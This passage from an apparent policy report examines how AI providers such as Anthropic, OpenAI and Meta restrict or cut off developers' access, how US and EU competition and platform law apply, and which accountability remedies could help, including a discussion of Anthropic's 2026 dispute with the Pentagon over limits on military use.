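In 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions with outside agent tools. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, which for a heavy user can cost far less than the same usage through the API. Some people logged in to outside tools, such as the coding agent OpenCode, with their subscriptions, and the tools made their requests appear to come from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic blocked this in January, saying that the tools broke its terms and produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made faults hard to trace. In April it stopped letting subscriptions cover outside tools, including the popular personal agent OpenClaw, because it had not designed its flat prices for such heavy use. People could keep using the tools if they paid by usage.

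Meta's case concerns access to customers. Companies use WhatsApp's business API to exchange messages with the app's users. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 15 January 2026 it would ban AI providers from using the API if a general-purpose chatbot was the main thing they offered. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about its flights, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT through the API. Meta said it had built the API for businesses serving their customers, and that chatbots sent more messages than its systems were designed to handle. WhatsApp users could still use Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, in the app.

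In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated. The European Commission opened a case that month covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order a temporary suspension there too. In March, Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. No competition authority appears to have ruled on Windsurf or on the limits on Claude subscriptions.

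### Four questions for a provider's explanation

All four decisions hurt a competitor, and in each case the company could give another reason for acting. Such a reason is more credible if the risk is specific, the provider holds its own products to the same rule, no milder measure would work, and an outsider can check the claim.

| Decision | Specific risk | Same rule for own products | Milder measure | Outside check |
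|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Cursor | Distillation, based on past conduct by sister companies | Hard to compare, since OpenAI owns the outputs' source | Yes, judging by the December deal | Musk's testimony is public; the contracts are not |
| Anthropic and Windsurf | No safety risk; a competitor's possible ownership and scarce capacity | No, Claude Code kept its access | Probably, such as a longer transition | The takeover reports, but not the capacity shortage |
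| Anthropic and subscription tools | Heavy use and missing diagnostic data | No, Claude Code stayed in the flat price | Anthropic already offered access at metered prices | Users can compare prices, but not Anthropic's costs |
| Meta and WhatsApp chatbots | Load on the business API | No, Meta AI stayed in the app | Yes, such as a fee or a limit on traffic | A regulator could inspect server records |

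OpenAI's explanation for cutting off Cursor was fairly specific about the past. It rested on an admission made in court, and SpaceX would have had both the outputs and a reason to use them. The explanation was much vaguer about Astra. OpenAI also planned to keep supplying the older models for 76 days to a company it said it couldn't trust. That makes sense if OpenAI thought distilling Astra would do far more harm than distilling older models, or if it wanted to protect Cursor's users. It would be strange if OpenAI believed misuse was already under way.

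OpenAI's alternatives for programmers are harder to judge. If programmers had used their own API keys, OpenAI would have had a direct contract with each of them and could have traced unusual requests more easily, as IDC notes. But the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled. An audited ban on storing or training on those answers would have dealt with distillation more directly than having programmers pay OpenAI themselves.

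Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf is the clearest case because Kaplan didn't present it as a safety measure. OpenAI had not bought Windsurf, and Anthropic could have waited to cut off access until the deal closed, though a company may reasonably not want a competitor to see how its best customers use its model. Anthropic's later support for Cursor makes the decision look less like a general rule against serving companies that competitors own. Brookings reports that in January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor to help develop xAI's own models. Seven months later, Anthropic promised more Claude capacity to Cursor, which by then belonged to the same company as xAI.

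The subscription limits were milder, since the makers of outside tools could still use Claude at the ordinary API price. The difference in price is harder to justify, because Claude subscriptions already had usage limits that capped how much an outside tool could consume. Anthropic can reply that Claude Code makes each request cheaper to serve by reusing text it has already processed, and that most subscribers never reach their limits. Only Anthropic has the figures. It could test its argument by offering the flat subscription price to any tool that meets a published standard for efficiency and diagnostic data.

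Meta's explanation is weakest on why it didn't use milder measures. If the trouble was the number of messages, Meta could have capped them or charged for them, and in March it offered to charge. The ban also depended on a product's purpose rather than its traffic, so it covered a general-purpose chatbot with 500 users but not an airline's assistant with five million.

These answers can't prove a motive. A provider may have a sound safety reason and also welcome the damage to a rival, and an explanation may be poor only because lawyers wrote it. But if the risk is vague, a milder measure is available and the provider's own product is exempt, an outsider has good reason to ask for more evidence.

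### When American law forbids a refusal

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids it from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding competitors. A developer who sues under Section 2 over a cut-off usually has to show first that the provider has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. The law sets no fixed market share for monopoly power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% would make a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% certainly would not.

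Even a monopolist can usually refuse to help a rival. The Supreme Court said so in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about access to a telephone network. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, requires judges to set prices and terms, and can make collusion easier.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, partly because it had given up sales for no convincing business reason. Lower courts have since kept the exception narrow. They generally look for a supplier that ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, and that gave up profit in a way that made sense only if it excluded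 a rival.

The Cursor notice fits part of that description, since OpenAI was prepared to end a relationship of nearly four years and give up the revenue. But OpenAI could cite the earlier breaches as a business reason, and monopoly power would be hard to show because Cursor has access to several other models. The price squeeze described above would also be hard to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that a supplier with no duty to sell to a rival generally has no duty to leave it a profit margin.

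### When EU law forbids a refusal

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. A company is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. Courts presume dominance at a stable market share of 50%, and the European Commission considers it unlikely below 40%. A provider with a share below 40% can usually drop a customer without breaking Article 102, whatever its motive.

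The traditional test for when a dominant company may refuse access to its services comes from *Bronner* (1998). A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said a refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification and concerned a service the newspaper couldn't do without. The newspaper could use the post or sell through shops, so its claim was unlikely to succeed.

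In February 2025, the court made the test easier to meet in cases against some platforms. Google had refused to ensure that an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers worked with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that the app's maker didn't have to prove that access was indispensable, only that the refusal could harm competition, because Google had developed Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could still justify refusing if making the app compatible was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security.

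A dominant AI provider could face the same argument, since providers build APIs for outside developers to use. It could defend a refusal on security grounds, but it would need evidence, and calling a customer untrustworthy would probably not be enough. EU law also treats unfair terms and price squeezes as possible abuses in their own right, so a provider might still break the law if it kept the account open but charged a ruinous price.

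This helps explain why regulators acted against Meta and not against OpenAI or Anthropic. WhatsApp has a very strong position in messaging in much of Europe, and a chatbot company can't persuade its users' friends and family to move to another app, whereas programmers can change models from a menu. The EU's separate rules on switching cloud providers wouldn't have helped Cursor either because, as Constantin notes, they protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider cuts them off.

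### The case for equal treatment

Brookings thinks current American law gives developers too little protection. It supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers, an idea from a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes what such a rule might contain. It might bar providers from cutting off customers for competing with them, giving their own applications faster service, or using customers' data to copy those customers' products. Ramzanali works at the Accelerator, so the two articles are not fully independent support for the idea.

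Ramzanali and Wheeler compare AI models to railways and telephone networks, whose owners had to serve everyone on equal terms. They report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class at Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, had built their products around AI, and that nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A founder who expects to lose access if the company succeeds may never start it, and nobody will count the product it would have made.

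The comparison with railways is imperfect because a farmer beside the only line had no other way to send grain to market, whereas a developer can often connect to a second model in a day. Brookings concedes that exclusion might fail for this reason, and points to capable, cheap open-weight models from China. Changing models still takes work. A firm that has spent a year adjusting its instructions and tests to Claude may find that another model with a similar benchmark score makes different mistakes in its product.

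The market shares behind the proposal may also be misleading. Brookings puts Anthropic at 40% of the business market at the end of 2025, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is a major investor in Anthropic and gains if other investors see Anthropic as the leader. They also measure spending, so a developer that replaces a $100,000 API bill with a downloaded model may almost disappear from them while using as much AI as before.

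Menlo's total of $37 billion covered business spending on generative AI, and about half of it went to applications. Brookings treats the total as the market that the three providers dominate, while Ramzanali and Wheeler treat it as payments for access to models. Both articles therefore make the market for model access look much larger than it was.

Even if the 40% figure is accurate, it wouldn't make Anthropic a monopolist in an American court, and it is at the edge of what the Commission usually considers dominance. Ramzanali and Wheeler still call Anthropic a "dominant supplier" in the Windsurf case. A court might define a narrower market, such as models for coding, where Anthropic's share could be higher. It would then have to decide whether programmers could reasonably switch to OpenAI's or Google's models. Cursor offers its users a choice of models, which suggests that many could.

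### The case for choosing customers

A provider has good reasons to want some freedom over whom it supplies. Computing capacity is limited, so serving a competitor's requests may delay those of other customers. The provider may also suspect misuse that it can't prove in court. If a rival that has already broken a contract buys one of the provider's customers, and the provider has to keep supplying that customer until the next breach, it would discover any distillation only after the rival had used its outputs to train a model.

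A ban on unreasonable discrimination wouldn't necessarily prevent a cut-off like Cursor's. OpenAI would have argued that a customer whose sister company had broken its terms was not in a similar situation to one with a clean record. SpaceX would have replied that Cursor's own record was clean and that Codex benefited from the decision. Someone would then have had to examine the contracts, the earlier breaches and the available safeguards, much as the four questions require.

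Such an inquiry takes time, and a business that has been cut off may not have much. Drawing on experience with the largest technology companies, Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that enforcement doesn't restore competition if it comes too late. Brookings considers Congress unlikely to pass a non-discrimination law soon. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already limits how designated gatekeepers can favour their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

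A minimum notice period would be a smaller change and easier to enforce, since nobody would have to prove a motive. Windsurf had less than five days to replace its supply of Claude. Cursor had 76 days, and the companies used that time and a short extension to reach a deal. A law or a standard contract could require 90 days' notice before a provider ends supply for commercial reasons or because a customer has a new owner. The provider could still suspend accounts immediately during an attack, as long as it recorded the evidence and suspended only the accounts involved. A notice period wouldn't give the customer access to new models, though, and a coding tool that has to wait three months for the best model may lose many users anyway.

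## Who can hold the rule-makers to account

A required notice period helps a developer only if someone can make the provider honour it. A suspended developer may also want an explanation, a new review by a person, a decision from someone outside the provider, its data back and compensation. What it can demand depends mostly on where it is based and what kind of service it has lost.

### Three developers under EU law

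Suppose three European businesses lose access on the same day: the Belgian security firm that uses OpenAI's models through the API, the business that sells the photo-cartoon app in Apple's App Store, and the one that wrote the bedtime-story app with a robot maker's SDK.

Four EU laws now in force might help them. The platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), fully applicable since February 2024, covers services that store or transmit what their users supply, and adds duties for platforms that also show it to the public. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts designated gatekeepers, including Apple for its App Store. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected devices and switching between cloud services.

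| Demand | API customer | Seller in Apple's store | Robot SDK user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only what the contract promises | 30 days before Apple closes the account, with exceptions | Only what the licence promises |
| Reasons | No clear right | Yes, under the platform-to-business regulation and often the DSA | No clear right |
| Human review | No clear right | Yes, under the DSA, for decisions about content | No clear right |
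| Outside decision | A court or arbitrator | Mediation, a certified dispute body or a court | A court or arbitrator |
| Data | Possibly an export when switching provider, under the Data Act | Data from customers' use of the app, under the DMA | The robot's data, under the Data Act, if the developer owns or leases one |
| Compensation | A claim under national contract law | The same, plus claims for breaches of the EU rules | A claim under national contract law |

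The app seller has by far the strongest position. Under the platform-to-business regulation, Apple must state the specific facts behind a suspension and the term it relied on by the time the suspension takes effect. It can skip the 30 days' notice if a law requires it to act faster. It can skip both the notice and the reasons if it can show that the developer repeatedly broke its terms. Apple could therefore withhold both by accusing a developer of repeated evasion, as it did with the maker of PhotoMagic, but it would have to prove the repetition if the developer challenged it.

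The DSA applies when a company acts against something a user supplied because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The company must disclose whether it used automated tools. All but the smallest platforms must let users complain for free for six months afterwards, and can't rely on software alone to decide those complaints. The user can then go to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

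The Belgian firm gets much less from these laws. The platform-to-business regulation probably doesn't apply, because the firm's customers are businesses and it finds them itself, rather than reaching consumers through OpenAI's API. Under the DSA, the firm could argue that OpenAI hosts files or customised models that it has uploaded. But the public doesn't see ordinary API requests or the answers to them, which makes the API look very different from a store or a social network. The DMA doesn't list AI models as a separate category. An API might count as cloud computing, which is listed, but the DMA's duties bind only services that the European Commission has designated.

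The Data Act gives whoever owns or leases a connected device a right to the data it generates. A robot developer that owns or leases a test robot could use this right, but one without a robot would need a customer to ask the maker to share the data. Neither could use the Act to regain access to the SDK. If the robot maker also ran a store that sold apps to European consumers, the platform-to-business regulation could cover removal from the store, but not the loss of the SDK licence.

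### How little of Claude the DSA covers

Anthropic's February 2026 report under the DSA shows how narrow the coverage can be, even for a product that millions of people use directly. Anthropic accepts that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but the report's overview doesn't list them. The overview mentions working with an outside search provider to block particular web addresses, which suggests that web search is covered. Anthropic also says the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

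A user whose conversation triggers a ban therefore can't tell from the overview whether the DSA applied to the decision. An API customer can tell even less, since the report doesn't cover the API. Anthropic may be reading the Act correctly, because legislators wrote it mainly for services that host and spread other people's content. But the company also decides, at least at first, which of its own decisions the Act covers.

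### The regulation that may disappear

The European Commission's plan to simplify the EU's digital laws would repeal the platform-to-business regulation, which gives app sellers their clearest right to notice. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, dates the plan to 19 November 2025. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still need a deal with the Parliament. The regulation applies in the meantime.

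The timing is odd, because regulators had only just begun to use the P2B Regulation. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes it as dormant for most of its existence. Then, in November 2025, Italy's communications regulator ordered Refurbed, an Austrian marketplace, to change its terms. Booking, the travel platform, changed its terms in January 2026, as a deadline set by the French regulator expired.

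The law firm Kennedys explains in *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* that the Commission presents its repeals as consolidation, with rules moving into other laws. Developers would have to rely on the DSA and the DMA instead, but these wouldn't cover every case. For example, a store too small to be a gatekeeper might expel a seller for suspected payment fraud, which has nothing to do with the content of the seller's app. If legislators dropped the regulation's rules on suspension without replacing them, that seller could lose its right to an explanation.

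Repeal would require legislators to rewrite the DMA's definitions of online intermediation services and search engines, because the DMA takes them from the regulation. ProMarket's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) suggests using the rewrite to adapt them to AI. At present, an AI service that answers questions without explicit references to online sources falls outside the DMA's definition of a search engine.

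### American routes

No general law in the United States requires a provider to notify a business it suspends or to give reasons, so a suspended developer usually starts with the contract. The contract is little help if it lets the provider suspend service at its own discretion. State contract law requires both sides to act in good faith, which might help a developer who can show that the provider invented a violation, but it rarely helps against a provider that used a power the contract plainly gave it.

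Even a developer who wins may recover little. Suppose a firm pays a provider $500 a month and loses $30,000 in profit during a mistaken suspension. If the contract excludes lost profits and caps damages at 12 months' fees, the firm can recover none of the $30,000 and at most $6,000 for any other losses. Its lawyer would probably cost more than $6,000. Arbitration can be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, but an arbitrator has to apply the same cap.

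The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but a developer can't sue under the FTC's statute. Some state consumer-protection laws do allow private lawsuits. California's unfair competition law, for example, lets a business that has lost money ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. The business can recover only money the defendant took from it, not lost sales. Antitrust law could bring larger awards, but refusing to supply a developer seldom violates it.

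### What the FTC and the new auditors will look at

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer-protection law and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

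None of these reported subjects is how providers treat suspended developers. The FTC could still address that indirectly. For example, if a provider promised that a person would review every appeal and then used software to reject them, the promise could be deceptive. But the FTC acts for the public, and even a successful case might not restore any accounts.

The outside auditors are an even less certain way to hold the rule-makers to account. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

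These commitments are voluntary, and the announced terms don't mention bans or appeals. An auditor checking internal controls could reasonably ask how often a company closes accounts by mistake, but nothing announced so far requires auditors to ask. Apple, Boston Dynamics and Unitree aren't among the six companies, so developers for phones and most robots would gain nothing even if auditors did.

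### What companies disclose about enforcement

Outsiders have trouble judging enforcement partly because companies publish their rules much more readily than their decisions. Klyman draws on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers scored 10 leading developers on what they made public. All 10 disclosed which uses they permitted and banned, but only three disclosed how they enforced the bans, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

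The overall results have since risen and then fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Some of the drop may be due to new and harder questions added between the two editions. The average also covers training data and computing power, among other things, so it can't show whether companies have become more or less open about enforcement. Anthropic's half-yearly counts of bans and appeals do show some progress since 2023.

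Klyman also points out that a company whose public policy bans weapons work can agree to different terms in a private contract with a weapons manufacturer. Regulators and the public may still assume that the published policy applies to everyone. Anthropic had such an arrangement with the US military, and the public learned its details mainly because the two sides had a dispute.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

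American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The policy for the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, was looser than Anthropic's commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the source of these details, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two bans and couldn't see directly how the department used the model.

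In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

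The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

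Because the department had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, and so far it has won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before acting. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

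On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a risk the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

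Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree to the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

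Lin based the California ruling partly on the government's failure to give Anthropic a chance to respond before its decision took effect. The government notified the company on 4 March that the decision was effective immediately, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Many suspended developers would recognise the complaint, but a developer that gets a similar email from Anthropic can't make the same argument, because the constitutional right to a fair process restricts the government and not private companies.

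### Who should set the limits on military use

Anthropic's case for refusing rests on what it knows about its product. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued instead that AI allows monitoring that existing law was never written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A brake maker can decline to sell its brakes for aircraft if it thinks they would fail, and few people would say it was interfering in aviation policy.

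The government's case is about who answers for military decisions. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that military authority and control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can vote out Anthropic's board. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander in the middle of an operation can't stop to ask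 whether a contract covers it.

The government's argument is strong against a supplier that could switch off a system in use, but the court record indicates that Anthropic couldn't do that. The argument is weaker on surveillance. "All lawful uses" is a less firm limit than it sounds, because government lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to challenge those interpretations. Anthropic's argument is also weaker if the company couldn't see how the department used Claude, because its two bans would then have given the public less protection than they appeared to.

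In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) proposes a general principle that seems to favour the government. Wang would let providers control the release of dangerous models, but would leave the final decision about a particular action to the organisation that carries it out and bears the consequences. Otherwise, a provider would have power over decisions whose consequences fall on someone else. The paper is about ordinary businesses, and Wang works for a company and promotes a system he designed for recording such decisions. The principle also fits a bank better than an army, because a bank that approves a bad loan loses its own money, while a mistaken strike or an unlawful search mainly harms people who are neither the provider nor its customer.

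Both sides can be right about most of this, because an elected government can set the rules for its armed forces and buy only from companies that accept them, and a company can decline the contract. Lin roughly agreed, accepting that the department was free to choose its supplier. The dispute became dangerous when the government went beyond ending the contract and tried to cut the company off from other customers. If a government can do that to a supplier for keeping a safety rule, other providers have a reason to drop theirs.

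### What each remedy would cost

Several remedies could make providers more accountable to developers. They differ in what they cost and in who could abuse them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for each decision | Low, if the provider already records the rule and the conduct | Abusers learn a little about detection; providers send vague templates |
| Independent appeals | A fee for each case, and an outsider reads private data | Resellers file appeals in bulk |
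| Audits of enforcement samples | Perhaps 1,000 hours of skilled review a year | The provider chooses a lenient auditor or a flattering sample |
| Notice before shutoff | The provider keeps serving a customer it distrusts | An attacker uses the extra time |
| Statutes in place of private rules | Years of drafting, then regulators and compliance staff | Officials punish critics; large firms lobby for rules that small rivals can't afford |

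Giving reasons is the cheapest remedy and makes appeals more useful, but it can't correct a mistake by itself.

Independent appeals can correct mistakes, but their cost grows with the number of cases. If 5% of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 had gone to an outside reviewer who charged $100 a case, the reviews would have cost about $2 million. A $50 deposit, returned to anyone who wins, would discourage bulk appeals. A reseller appealing 5,000 bans would have to put up $250,000, while an honest developer appealing one would risk $50. Someone would have to waive the deposit for people who couldn't afford it.

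Audits are better at measuring how often a provider is wrong. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and finds that 40 were mistakes. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 5.4%. If each case took an hour to review at $150 an hour, the audit would cost $150,000, far less than reviewing every appeal. It would also show whether particular groups, such as security researchers, are wrongly banned more often than others, provided the auditor drew enough of their cases. The auditor would have to choose the sample and publish the result even if the provider disliked it. The DSA already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, including Apple's App Store. But an audit doesn't help the 40 people who were wrongly banned unless the provider also has to reopen their cases.

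Advance notice suits commercial decisions and minor violations, but not attacks in progress. During an attack, a provider could suspend the account first, then give reasons and a review within, say, two working days. The provider would need to define emergencies narrowly so that it couldn't skip advance notice for every suspension.

Statutes apply to users of downloaded models as well as a provider's customers, and they take the decision away from a company with a commercial interest in it. But they are slow, and the Pentagon dispute shows that officials can also misuse power over AI companies. Legislators can reduce both problems by regulating the procedure and leaving most of the rules to providers. For example, the platform-to-business regulation requires Apple to explain its decision to developers it removes, who can go to court to enforce that duty, but it doesn't dictate which apps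 Apple must accept.
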